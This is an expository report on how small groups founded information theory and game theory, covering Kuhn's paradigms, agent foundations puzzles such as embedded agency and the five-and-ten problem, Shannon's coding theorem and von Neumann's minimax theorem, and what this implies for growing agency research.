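# How small teams founded new theoretical fields, and what this implies for agency research

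## What it means to found a formal field, and what agency research studies

Small numbers of people founded information theory, game theory, cybernetics and causal inference in the twentieth century. Information theory measures how much information a message contains and how fast a channel can carry it. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Cybernetics studies feedback and control in machines and animals. Causal inference studies when data can show that one thing causes another. People had discussed all of these subjects in ordinary language for years before anyone wrote definitions exact enough to use in proofs.

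Agency research is a younger attempt to do the same for the idea of an agent, which is roughly something that takes in information and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A person is an agent, a stone is not, and a thermostat is debatable. Much of the work is called agent foundations, and most of it comes from people worried about the safety of artificial intelligence. These researchers are few and disagree on the basic definitions. Some of them want many more people to join the field. The older fields offer some evidence about whether more researchers would speed up the theory or lead the field to neglect its central problem in favor of easier work.

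### Research before a paradigm

The usual vocabulary for a subject in this condition comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for an achievement novel enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before Newton, there was no generally accepted view of light. Some writers thought it was particles leaving bodies, and others thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, chose freely which observations to explain, and argued against the other schools as much as they wrote about light. Kuhn considered these writers scientists and thought Newton built on their findings, but he called the sum of their efforts "something less than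 science".

Kuhn's fuller example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group treated attraction and the generation of charge by friction as fundamental, and put off studying conduction. Another treated repulsion as equally fundamental. A third started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid, which led several of its members to try bottling it. This produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, which at least two people developed independently in the 1740s. The best argument for Benjamin Franklin's theory was that it explained the jar, and electricians adopted the theory even though it did not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. They then stopped re-arguing the fundamentals and studied selected effects in much more detail, with equipment built for the purpose.

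The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that before a paradigm, schools spend much of their energy disputing fundamentals with one another, so even a single school advances with difficulty. A paradigm suggests puzzles and ways to attack them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. Extra people therefore seem much more useful after a paradigm than before, since only then can they take separate puzzles and trust each other's answers. But the breakthrough comes from one of the competing schools, and nobody knows beforehand which, so having more schools may improve the chances of getting it.

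Kuhn called the division into pre- and post-paradigm periods "much too schematic", and in a postscript to the second edition conceded that the early schools have paradigms too. On this revised view, a field matures when it acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed. Kuhn also set aside mathematics, whose first paradigms are prehistoric, and specialties such as biochemistry that arose by recombining mature ones. This makes the scheme hard to apply to information theory or game theory, which are largely mathematical and drew on mature subjects. In the postscript, Kuhn expected a typical scientific community to have perhaps a hundred members and thought a revolution could take place in one of fewer than twenty-five, so a small group is not unusual in itself.

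### "Pre-paradigmatic" among alignment researchers

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, often call their subject pre-paradigmatic but rarely define the word. People on the forums where much of this work appears repeatedly complain that those who use the word share no precise idea of what it means, and that most of them have not read Kuhn.

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, is an exception. Its short wiki entry *Pre-paradigmatic* explains that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but that its researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Kuhn's early schools agreed on less, since they differed even over which phenomena mattered. It is safer to adopt the looser sense, in which research is pre-paradigmatic when researchers do not yet agree on the problems,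 the methods or the standards of success.

The vagueness has practical consequences, because people who use the word disagree about the way out. Some think researchers should work hard to explain their frames to each other until a common one spreads. Others answer that a paradigm wins by solving a problem that supporters of rival paradigms already consider important. Kuhn's account of Franklin and the Leyden jar favours the second view. If that view is right, discussion is useful mainly because researchers learn which problems their rivals would be impressed to see solved.

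### A test, and the questions for each case

To compare cases, this report treats a formal field as founded once a publication gives definitions and at least one central result that outsiders can extend without the founders. Someone with the right training must be able to use the paper to prove something further, or find a mistake in it. The test does not require rival approaches to die out or the theory to turn out to be useful. It is narrower than Kuhn's test for a paradigm and easier to apply, because dating a publication is easier than judging what a whole community believes.

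It also separates founders from precursors and adopters. Precursors worked on the problem earlier, and their ideas may well survive in the finished theory. The founding team produced the defining formalism. Adopters later extend, teach or apply it. Where one draws these lines greatly affects how many people seem to have founded a field, since counting precursors adds many names and forgetting them can leave only one. Kuhn apologised for the "unfortunate simplification" of tagging a long episode with one name, and naming any founding team simplifies the history in the same way.

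The questions for each case are these:

- Who produced the formalism, and how many of them were there?
- Who paid them, and what did that leave them free to do?
- How many years passed between the team's first dated work on the problem and the defining publication? This is the time to formalism.
- How many more years passed before people outside the founders' circle used the theory routinely? This is the time to uptake.
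- What happened to the work as headcount, the number of people on the subject, grew?

The question about money is there because a team can be small for different reasons. Its members may have worked best that way, or nobody may have been willing to pay for a larger team.

### First puzzle: an agent inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces this puzzle with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and choose the presses that score best, without ever having to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so no complete model of it fits in her head. She is also made of the same material as the world, so she can alter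 herself and needs some way to know whether the alteration is an improvement. Finally, she will in fact take only one action, and it is unclear what it means to call that action better than the others.

There is already a theory for Alexei. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent facing an unknown environment. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, and gives each program $q$ that computes such an environment the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments, but it is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among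 those the first one considers, so theorems that assume the true environment is among them no longer apply.

An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this is the most direct way to embed AIXI, but people usually assumed without proof that it fails, and nobody appears to have analysed it in detail. A natural variant of a well-known model apparently went without detailed analysis for about twenty-five years, which suggests that there was work here for more people to do, or at least that few people wanted to do it.

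Self-prediction creates a separate difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will not take the ten, the value of taking the ten is undefined under ordinary conditional probability, because calculating it requires dividing by the probability of taking the ten, which is zero.

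An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. One such agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take five I get $x$, and if I take ten I get $y$". If it proves one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. One sentence of this form, $P$, is "if I take five I get five, and if I take ten I get zero".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. With enough search time the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
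2. It then gets five, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is true as well, because it begins with "if I take ten", which is false, and in logic a false condition implies anything.
3. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, and the agent can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever one can prove "if $P$ is provable then $P$ is true", one can prove $P$ itself.

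$P$ is therefore provable, and the agent takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly by making ten the default and five the action that follows a proof, but their general point still holds. A false belief about an action can stop the agent from ever taking it and discovering that the belief is false. More thinking does not help, because the reasoning contains no mistake. The theory lacks a definition of "what would happen if I did otherwise" for an agent that can know what it will do.

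*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) continues work on the puzzle by treating agent and environment as a single process with no outside input. Two histories count as the same state if they give identical probabilities for all future actions and observations together. This defines a joint model precisely, but describing what the coupled system will do does not by itself give an agent inside the system a way to compare actions.

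### Second puzzle: finding goals in a system

When a mouse in a maze keeps moving towards the cheese, an observer concludes that it wants the cheese. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues that makes this inference precise. Behaviour is goal-directed towards some measure of success to the extent that it can be predicted well by assuming the mouse is optimising that measure. The score is lowest for random wandering and highest when each move is the only optimal one.

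Goal-directedness becomes hard to measure when the maze has no cheese, because all strategies are then equally good and wandering looks the same as searching. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect, so the mouse without cheese scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the maximum, so every behaviour ties. Researchers can fix such cases, for instance by first measuring what the system is capable of. Deciding how broadly to define the goal is a harder problem, since the same steps fit a mouse that wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or merely not to be hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

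Agency researchers have a reason to look inside the system instead. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* argues that a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, but that agent-like structure implies behaviour that generalises. Finding that structure would therefore help anyone worried about what an AI system will do in new circumstances.

Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, tried to state when behaviour implies structure in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). Structure here means a model of the world, a module that plans, and a representation of values. The obvious counterexample is a giant look-up table listing an action for every possible sequence of observations, which could behave perfectly without any of these parts. But such a table grows exponentially with time, so a limit on description length excludes it. Altair's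 sketch runs every policy (a rule for turning observations into actions) in a wide class of environments for $t$ steps, and keeps those whose performance falls short of the ideal by at most $\delta$ and whose description is no longer than $n$. The aim is to prove that each remaining policy has a degree of agent structure of at least $1-\epsilon(t,\delta,n)$, where $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows and $\delta$ shrinks.

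Nobody could prove that claim as it stands, because Altair says "degree of agent structure" ranges from 0 to 1 but doesn't define it. Altair acknowledges that the claim is not yet even a conjecture, and adds that a disproof would be equally exciting. By the test above, the agent structure problem had not founded a formal field in 2024. Other researchers don't agree much on what to define either. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) lists accounts of agency based on goal-directedness, a first-person perspective, independence, self-modelling and intentional action, and objects that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular.

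The two puzzles also have different settings. Altair keeps a clean boundary between policy and environment, as in Alexei's game, because embedded agency looks substantially harder. Researchers in the field do not yet work with the same objects, even if Dovetail is right that they agree on a cluster of problems.

### Why agency researchers look to older fields

People in the research culture that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant worked, often say "We are confused about agency." An insider's essay, *We are confused about agency*, describes the phrase as a sign of membership that people usually offer as an argument for delaying AI until certain mathematics is done. On that view, how quickly the mathematics can be done matters a great deal, and so does any precedent for it.

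Experimental science is a poor precedent for agency research. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as studying a real phenomenon by almost purely mathematical means, without being certain which mathematical objects are the right ones, and finds it hard to see what an experiment would add. Altair prefers the comparison with Alan Turing, who defined computation mathematically in 1936, before general-purpose electronic computers existed. Altair describes Turing as aiming for better computers, but the 1936 paper answered a question in logic, which makes the parallel looser. The 2024 post's model for settling on a definition is Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who derived a measure of information from a few intuitive axioms. People found the derivation a convincing reason to adopt the measure. A theorem showing that robust success implies one particular structure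 might give them a similar reason to adopt a definition of "agent", and would partly answer Rajcic and Søgaard.

A commenter on Altair's essay objects that such examples are a selection, because people remember the intuitive notions that became clean mathematics and forget the many that did not. The commenter adds that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Another commenter replies with a list that includes relativity, Turing machines and information theory, and points out that most experiments come to nothing too. The reply shows that formalising an intuitive notion can succeed and that the successes were valuable, but not how often attempts succeed. We cannot estimate those odds from four more successes either, but we can learn from them in more detail how intuitive notions were formalised.

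### Three meanings of scaling headcount

Altair ends the essay hoping for as many agent foundations researchers as there were nuclear physicists or cosmologists. This hope is about the size of the whole field, which is easy to confuse with the size of a team.

Suppose a field has forty researchers in ten teams of four. A funder could merge them into four teams of ten, which would make the teams larger but leave the field the same size. Or the funder could pay for ten more teams of four, each free to try its own definitions, which would double the number of independent attempts. Or the field could grow to four hundred people through students, new jobs and specialists from neighbouring fields, with nobody deciding how they group themselves or what they work on.

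A field can gain teams without gaining any that work on its original problem. The newcomers might all extend one existing formalism, or take up questions that are easier to finish and publish. The danger is dilution, a fall in the share or visibility of work that advances the central problem. Both can fall even as the amount of such work rises. If eight of a field's forty people work on the five-and-ten problem, and later twenty of four hundred do, the number working on it has more than doubled while their share has fallen from 20% to 5%. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the twenty can still find each other's papers.

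## Information theory: one author in an industrial laboratory

Information theory comes closest of the four fields to having a single founder. Claude Shannon, a 32-year-old mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in two parts in July and October 1948. Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran almost the entire American telephone system and had good reason to want to know how much a wire or a radio link could carry. Other people were working on the same question, and several found part of the answer in 1948.

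### What engineers knew before Shannon

The first general results came from work on the telegraph. In 1924 Harry Nyquist of AT&T worked out that the speed of sending is roughly $K \log m$, where $m$ is the number of current levels the sender can use and $K$ is a constant. In 1928 Ralph Hartley of Bell Labs looked for a measure for comparing telegraphs, telephones and television. He ignored what a message means and treated it as a series of choices from a fixed set of symbols. There are 26 possible messages of one letter, 676 of two and 17,576 of three. Hartley wanted a telegram of twenty letters to count for only twice as much as one of ten, so he measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages.

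Neither Nyquist's nor Hartley's formula included noise, the random disturbance that every real signal picks up. Lundheim explains in *On Shannon and “Shannon’s formula”* that noise limits how many levels a receiver can tell apart, a number both men took as given.

Inventors meanwhile took opposite approaches to bandwidth, the range of frequencies a signal occupies. Edwin Armstrong's wide-band FM radio (1936) reduced noise by using more bandwidth. Homer Dudley's vocoder (1939) sent speech in less bandwidth than the speech itself occupied, by transmitting instructions for a machine that recreated it at the other end. John Pierce, a Bell Labs engineer who knew Shannon well, recalled the period in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) as one of interesting special cases and inconclusive general theories.

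During the war, Norbert Wiener at MIT, working on anti-aircraft guns, treated the tracked path of a plane as a signal mixed with random error and used statistics to separate the two. Bell Labs engineers built a secret telephone link between Washington and London that measured the speech signal at regular intervals, rounded each measurement to a number and combined the numbers with a random key. They also worked on pulse-code modulation, which sends such numbers as on-off pulses. By 1945 Shannon's colleagues were used to the idea of sending a voice as digits.

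### Nine years, much of it in spare time

Shannon's first dated work on the problem is a February 1939 letter to Vannevar Bush, his mentor at MIT. Guizzo (2003) reports in *The Essential Message* that Shannon told Bush he had been working "off and on" on the general properties of systems for transmitting "intelligence", the engineers' word for information. Counting from this letter, the time to formalism is nine years, or eight if one starts from 1940, when Shannon took up a fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and told his adviser there, the mathematician Hermann Weyl, that he wanted to work on the transmission of information.

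Both figures overstate the labour, because Shannon worked on information theory at night, at home. He had joined Bell Labs in 1941, in a group of mathematicians under Thornton Fry who advised the company's engineers and the military. Bell Labs paid him to help predict the flight of aircraft and to check that the secret telephone's encryption was unbreakable. He later said that his ideas on information theory were mostly in place between 1943 and 1945, and blamed laziness and the war for the delay until 1948. His paid work did overlap with these ideas. A classified report on cryptography that he wrote in 1945 contains a good deal of information theory, and he promised more in a footnote.

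The mathematicians could also do research that no engineering department had requested. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, an interview with Liversidge (1987), Shannon said that nobody at Bell Labs told him what to work on, and that he could have done the same at a university but not at a company "more aimed at a particular goal". He was looking back fondly after forty years, and his account fits the wartime years badly. But it helps explain why the team was one person, since nobody assigned the project and so nobody decided that one was the right number.

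Collaborators might not have helped Shannon much, because it is hard to share work on a problem that one person cannot yet explain to another. He had able people around him but got little from them on this subject. Alan Turing, who had lunch with him several times during a two-month visit to Bell Labs in 1943, gave him what Shannon called "a fair amount of negative feedback". Fry claimed to have told Shannon that Nyquist and Hartley had neglected noise, but Shannon did not remember it. In 1947 Shannon asked Brockway McMillan, the mathematician in the next office, to help prove a theorem and drew him a diagram. McMillan told Guizzo that he could not work out what Shannon wanted proved until he read the paper.

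### The theorem

Shannon began by describing the source of messages as a random process, a mechanism that picks one symbol after another according to probabilities. The probabilities can depend on the symbols already picked, as E is likely after TH in English. This let him improve on Hartley, whose measure works only if all messages are equally likely. If a source picks symbol $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently each time, it produces on average

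$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits per symbol. Shannon called $H$ the entropy, because physicists already used that word for a quantity with the same form. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has about 0.88, because its results are less surprising. A letter picked at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that Shannon, who had a person guess the next letter of a text over and over, put it in 1951 at about 1 bit per letter. A good enough code could therefore fit a thousand letters of English into about a thousand bits.

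Shannon also described the channel with probabilities, those of each possible output given each input. Its capacity is the most information that the output can provide about the input, over all ways of choosing the input. The central theorem states that if the source produces information more slowly than the capacity, some encoding of the messages makes errors as rare as anyone likes, but if it produces information faster, errors are unavoidable.

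Engineers found the second half hard to believe. Suppose a channel randomly flips 11% of the bits sent through it. The usual remedy was to send each bit several times and take a majority vote. Three copies reduce the error rate to about 3.4% and five copies to about 1.1%, but the transmission rate falls to a third and then a fifth, and it approaches zero as the error rate does. Yet this channel has a capacity of about half a bit per bit sent, so there are codes that transmit at a rate of 0.49 with almost no errors.

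The reasoning, in outline, goes like this:

1. In a long block of $n$ bits the noise almost always flips close to 11% of them. There are roughly $2^{n/2}$ ways of doing so, and each block sent can therefore arrive as any of about $2^{n/2}$ different blocks. Shannon drew this as a fan of lines spreading from one point, which was the diagram that baffled McMillan.
2. There are $2^n$ possible blocks altogether, so about $2^n / 2^{n/2} = 2^{n/2}$ fans fit without much overlap. That is enough to label $2^{n/2}$ messages, or $n/2$ bits' worth.
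3. Take slightly fewer messages than that and give each one a block at random. Averaged over all such random codes, the chance that the receiver confuses two messages shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.
4. At least one code must be as good as the average.

This proves that good codes exist without producing one. It also relies on long blocks, which take time to encode and decode.

The formula most engineers remembered is a special case. For a channel with bandwidth $W$, average signal power $P$ and the standard model of random noise with power $N$, the capacity is

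$$C = W \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right) \text{ bits per second.}$$

A telephone line has a bandwidth of about 3,000 Hz. If the signal power $P$ is 1,000 times the noise power $N$, the line's capacity is $C = 3{,}000 \times \log_2(1001)$, or about 29,900 bits per second. *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule* (Rioul and Magossi, 2014) quotes a rough explanation from an article Shannon published in 1949. The receiver can distinguish about $\sqrt{(P+N)/N}$ levels of the signal, here about 31.6, so each reading gives it just under 5 bits. A signal of bandwidth $W$ allows $2W$ independent readings a second, here 6,000, and multiplying the bits per reading by this rate again gives about 29,900 bits per second. Doubling the transmitter's power would add only about 3,000 bits per second.

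### How near the others were

Seven other people arrived at something like this formula in or around 1948. In his paper, Shannon acknowledged Wiener, William Tuller of MIT and an H. Sullivan, for whom he gave no reference. Rioul and Magossi add Jacques Laplume, a French engineer who published first, in April 1948, followed by Stanford Goldman in May, C. W. Earp in June and André Clavier in December.

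Except for Wiener, everyone whose derivation survives reasoned in much the same way. They treated the noise as the smallest change in amplitude that a receiver can detect, counted the levels that fit into the signal's range and took the logarithm. Tuller's version is $2W\log_2(1 + S/N)$ bits per second, where $S$ and $N$ are here amplitudes instead of powers. For the telephone line above, it gives about 30,200 bits per second, within 1% of Shannon's figure. When signal and noise are equally strong, it gives 6,000, compared with Shannon's 3,000. Rioul and Magossi show that the level-counting argument does give the exact capacity of a different channel, in which the signal's amplitude is limited and the noise is spread evenly between two fixed values.

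Tuller explained in his 1949 article that he had heard of Shannon's work in the spring of 1946, just after finishing his own basic work, and learned the details only in the summer of 1948. Wiener came even closer to Shannon's theory in *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that launched his much wider programme on control and communication. He used probabilities and a measure of information almost identical to Shannon's, and derived the same capacity formula. But he did not apply it to a particular communication problem, and he was interested in filtering noise out of a received signal, whereas Shannon asked what the sender could do beforehand. Pierce had heard from "competent people" that Wiener assumed he already knew what Shannon had done and never found out.

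So engineers would almost certainly have had the capacity formula by the end of 1948 without Shannon, but none of the other known derivations includes the coding theorem. Lundheim likewise argues that the formula was due by then, while the general theory was ahead of its time. Robert Fano, who taught the subject at MIT from 1951, told Guizzo that he could think of nobody who could have guessed that such a theory existed. Admirers do say such things about founders, and we can't know how long the theorem would have taken to appear without Shannon. Still, seven people had the formula and did not go on to the theorem, which suggests a delay of years.

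The seven also make "one author" a weaker argument for small fields. The founding team had one member, but he worked among a great many engineers and mathematicians, in several countries, who were struggling with the same practical question. Many of them had just been paid to think about signals and noise during the war.

### What happened when others joined

Engineers and mathematicians wrote to ask for copies, and so did economists, psychologists, sociologists and linguists. Mathematicians were the slowest to be impressed. Joseph Doob, who soon became an authority on random processes, complained in a 1949 review that it was not always clear that Shannon's "mathematical intentions are honorable". The paper's proofs did have gaps, but Shannon told Liversidge that Doob had not read the paper carefully.

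Pierce wrote that most of the papers published on information theory through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. People estimated how many bits per second the eye and the ear take in, wrote about the entropy of gases, or speculated about language and the brain. Physicists, biologists, physiologists, psychologists and engineers met at a symposium in London in September 1950, and Pierce thought the material there was largely irrelevant too. The first volume of the field's own journal has a glossary of physiological terms on its fifth page, according to the contents listed in dblp's *Transactions of the IRE Professional Group on Information Theory, Volume 1, 1953*. Fano later blamed the name. Rioul (2018) quotes him in *This is IT* as saying that neither he nor Shannon liked "information theory", because the theory is about the transmission of information and many people did not understand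 this.

Pierce did not count papers, and he defined relevant work narrowly. It had to concern the rate of a source and deliberate coding for a channel, which excludes even most of *Cybernetics*. He accepted work as "germane and sound" from only five people: Shannon, Tuller, Stephen Rice, Richard Hamming and Marcel Golay. Three of them worked at Bell Labs. Rioul and Magossi think Pierce was unfair to Tuller, but they conflate two separate passages, and he included Tuller among the five.

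A running bibliography kept by Frans Stumpers, a researcher at Philips in the Netherlands, gives a rough measure of the field's growth. *A bibliography of Information Theory (communication theory-cybernetics)* (Stumpers, 1953) filled 60 pages. Supplements added 17 pages in September 1955, 17 in June 1957 and 27 in March 1960 (Stumpers, 1960).

| Published | Pages | Months since previous list | Pages per year |
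|---|---|---|---|
| November 1953 | 60 | – | – |
| September 1955 | 17 | 22 | 9.3 |
| June 1957 | 17 | 21 | 9.7 |
| March 1960 | 27 | 33 | 9.8 |

The bibliography doubled in a little over six years, but the supplements grew at a nearly constant rate, which one would not expect of a craze. Pages are a crude measure, and one man can list only so much. The subject headings are more informative. They include hearing, vision, linguistics, the nervous system, group learning, optics and games, while coding shares the last of eleven headings with pulse modulation and multiplexing.

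Shannon himself lost patience in 1956. He wrote in an editorial, "The Bandwagon", that information theory had become fashionable in biology, psychology, linguistics, economics and elsewhere, and had perhaps grown in reputation "beyond its actual accomplishments" (quoted in Noll, *Claude E. Shannon*). He was at least as hard on people within the field, asking them for research instead of exposition and saying that a few first-rate papers were worth more than many half-finished ones, which wasted their readers' time. That year he left Bell Labs for MIT, and he gradually stopped working on the subject. Doob was still unconvinced in 1959. In *Editorial*, a guest piece for the field's journal, he wrote that an outsider was struck by how few theoretical results there were.

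This looks like dilution, but it may not have slowed work on the central problem. A physiologist who spent 1951 estimating the capacity of the ear would probably not have proved coding theorems instead. A small number of people did the central work in those years. McMillan published a more rigorous version of the theory for statisticians in 1953, and Aleksandr Khinchin published another in the Soviet Union the same year. Fano asked his graduate students at MIT to find better proofs. One of them worked out the most efficient way to turn symbols into bits, and another completed the proof that nearly error-free communication is possible at any rate up to capacity. MIT had a regular course in 1951 and Khinchin's paper appeared in 1953, so uptake took between three and five years.

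Newcomers contributed most to finding the good codes, a problem Shannon had left open. Hamming devised his codes because errors in relay computers annoyed him, and Pierce notes that he owed nothing to information theory. Error-correcting codes use codewords so different that a damaged one still resembles the original more than any other. For instance, each of four letters can be sent as one of 00000, 00111, 11100 and 11011. Any two of these differ in at least three places, so the receiver can repair any single flipped bit. Sending a plain two-bit label three times gives the same protection but takes six bits instead of five. Shannon cited one of Hamming's codes in his 1948 paper, before Hamming had published it. Golay read the example there and in 1949 published a new code that Hamming's 1950 paper did not include. Rice showed in 1950 that with random codes the chance of error can fall exponentially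 as the blocks get longer.

After that, progress was slow, even though the field had a clear goal. By the mid-1960s some people thought information theory was finished, because the theorems had proofs and the existing codes seemed good enough. Others had codes that no affordable machine could run. NASA's Pioneer 9, launched in 1968, was the first spacecraft to carry a digital coding system, which extended the range at which Earth could receive its signals by 40%. Microchips became cheap in the 1970s. Throughout this time anyone with a new code could calculate how far it fell short of capacity, so thousands of people who had never met Shannon could work on the problem separately and agree on whose code was closest. In 1993, forty-five years after the theorem, French researchers presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. These came so close to capacity that veterans of the field at first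 assumed there was a mistake.

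## Game theory: two authors, then a funded group of mathematicians

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. By 1949 the US Navy and Air Force were paying young mathematicians to extend it. Game theory is therefore a better case than information theory for studying what extra people do in the first years after a field is founded. It also started more slowly, because von Neumann proved the central theorem in the 1920s and then left the subject alone for more than ten years.

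### A theorem about parlour games

In 1921 the French mathematician Émile Borel asked whether some way of playing a game is better than all others. By a way of playing he meant a code that fixes in advance what the player will do in every circumstance, which game theorists now call a strategy. Once each player has picked a strategy, no decisions remain, so even a long game like chess reduces to a single simultaneous choice and a table of results. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, credits Borel with this idea and von Neumann with working it out in full. Borel's notes settled games with three and five strategies, according to a 1995 review of *Toward a History of Game Theory*. Von Neumann proved the general theorem, which he presented at Göttingen in December 1926 and published in 1928.

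A small example shows what he proved. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time, and Column pays Row the amount in the table. A negative amount means Row pays Column. One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

| | Column one | Column two |
|---|---|---|
| **Row one** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row two** | −2 | 4 |

If Row always picks row one, the worst result is −1, and if Row always picks row two, it is −2. So the most Row can guarantee with a fixed choice is −1. Column could lose as much as 3 with one fixed choice and 4 with the other, so the best Column can guarantee is to lose no more than 3. These guarantees are far apart, so each player would want to know the other's choice in advance.

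Von Neumann closed the gap with mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Row picks row one with probability $p$. Row's average winnings are $3p - 2(1-p) = 5p - 2$ against column one and $-p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 5p$ against column two. Raising $p$ increases the first amount and decreases the second, so Row's guaranteed average is highest where they are equal, at $p = 0.6$. Row then wins 1 on average whatever Column does. If Column picks column one with probability $q$, Row wins on average $4q - 1$ with row one and $4 - 6q$ with row two. These are equal at $q = 0.5$, where Row wins 1 on average with either row.

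Row can therefore make sure of winning at least 1 on average, and Column can make sure of losing no more than 1. This number is the value of the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the two guarantees meet like this in every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. If $A$ is the table and $x$ and $y$ are the players' mixed strategies, then

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{T} A y = \min_y \max_x \; x^{T} A y.$$

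Row could announce the 0.6 probability in advance without losing anything, as long as the actual draw stayed secret. But the strategy is cautious. Against a foolish opponent who always picks column one, it wins only 1 on average, while always picking row one would win 3.

### Sixteen years, with under three of joint work

Von Neumann spent most of the sixteen years between his 1928 theorem and the book on other work. Historians used to think he had kept working on games during that time, because he used similar mathematics in a 1937 paper on economic growth. Leonard's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* credits the historian Tinne Kjeldsen with showing that the connection was accidental.

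Morgenstern, meanwhile, was directing a business-cycle institute in Vienna and worrying about the common assumption in economics that people foresee everything relevant to their decisions. If my best choice depends on yours and yours on mine, we can keep guessing about each other forever. In a 1935 paper, Morgenstern argued that only an arbitrary decision could end the guessing. The mathematician Eduard Čech heard him speak on this and told him that von Neumann's 1928 paper dealt with similar questions. Morgenstern was too busy to read it, according to MacTutor's *Oskar Morgenstern*. Von Neumann's paper did solve this problem for zero-sum games, since a player who mixes as Row does above doesn't need to guess.

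Germany annexed Austria in 1938 while Morgenstern was visiting the United States. He lost his right to teach in Vienna and took a three-year lectureship at Princeton University, partly because it was near the Institute for Advanced Study, which paid von Neumann to do research with no teaching duties. The university paid Morgenstern a salary, and he could meet mathematicians in its mathematics building, Fine Hall. The university's mathematicians had shared the building with the Institute's during the 1930s. *Oral history project preserves recollections of golden era in Princeton mathematics* (Savani, 1984) describes the afternoon teas in its common room as the hub of the community. In February 1939 von Neumann and the physicist Niels Bohr invited Morgenstern to tea there.

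Von Neumann was already returning to games before he and Morgenstern worked together. In November 1939 he offered to lecture on the subject in Seattle and mentioned a lot of unpublished material on poker. Leonard (2009), in *New Light on von Neumann*, thinks that the political collapse of Europe drew him back. That December, von Neumann wrote to a friend that three or four enemies, not two, seemed to be facing one another, and the theory he later built was about coalitions. The dates fit this explanation, but Leonard admits that no archive can show what von Neumann was thinking.

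Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked quickly. They talked for hours in the spring of 1940, mainly about mathematical economics, and by October von Neumann had typed a draft with the main definitions for games with any number of players. Morgenstern tried to simplify the theory, and von Neumann suggested a book. They had a first chapter in September 1941 and a complete manuscript at the end of 1942, about two and a half years after the summer of 1940. For much of that time von Neumann was also advising the military on ballistics, explosives and naval mines, so, like Shannon, he founded a field while doing war work.

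The time to formalism is about eighteen years, counting from the Göttingen talk to the book. One could argue that the 1928 paper already passes the test for a formal field, since it has definitions and a theorem that a stranger could extend. That would give one founder and about two years, instead of two founders and about eighteen. The book is the better endpoint because it reached well beyond two-person games and readers came to Princeton to extend it.

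It is also debatable whether Morgenstern was a founder in the same sense as von Neumann. Leonard says von Neumann did all the mathematics, while Morgenstern wrote the introduction and served as a catalyst and sounding board. Von Neumann seems to have needed someone to talk to. In the summer of 1940 a former student, Israel Halperin, came to his house in the mornings and listened for an hour and a half while he worked out the theory aloud. Halperin felt he was witnessing the start of something but wasn't comfortable with the material. Morgenstern was much less of a mathematician than Halperin but cared far more about the result. The encyclopedia entry *Morgenstern, Oskar* repeats an unverified story that von Neumann said he would never have written the book without Morgenstern.

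### What the book left unfinished

In the book's simplest three-player game, any two players can team up and take 1 from the third. Von Neumann reasoned that the winners would split it evenly, because a player who demanded more could lose their partner to the third player. But no single split is stable, since the loser can always try to break up the winning pair. His solution was therefore the whole set of three outcomes, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$, $(\tfrac12, -1, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

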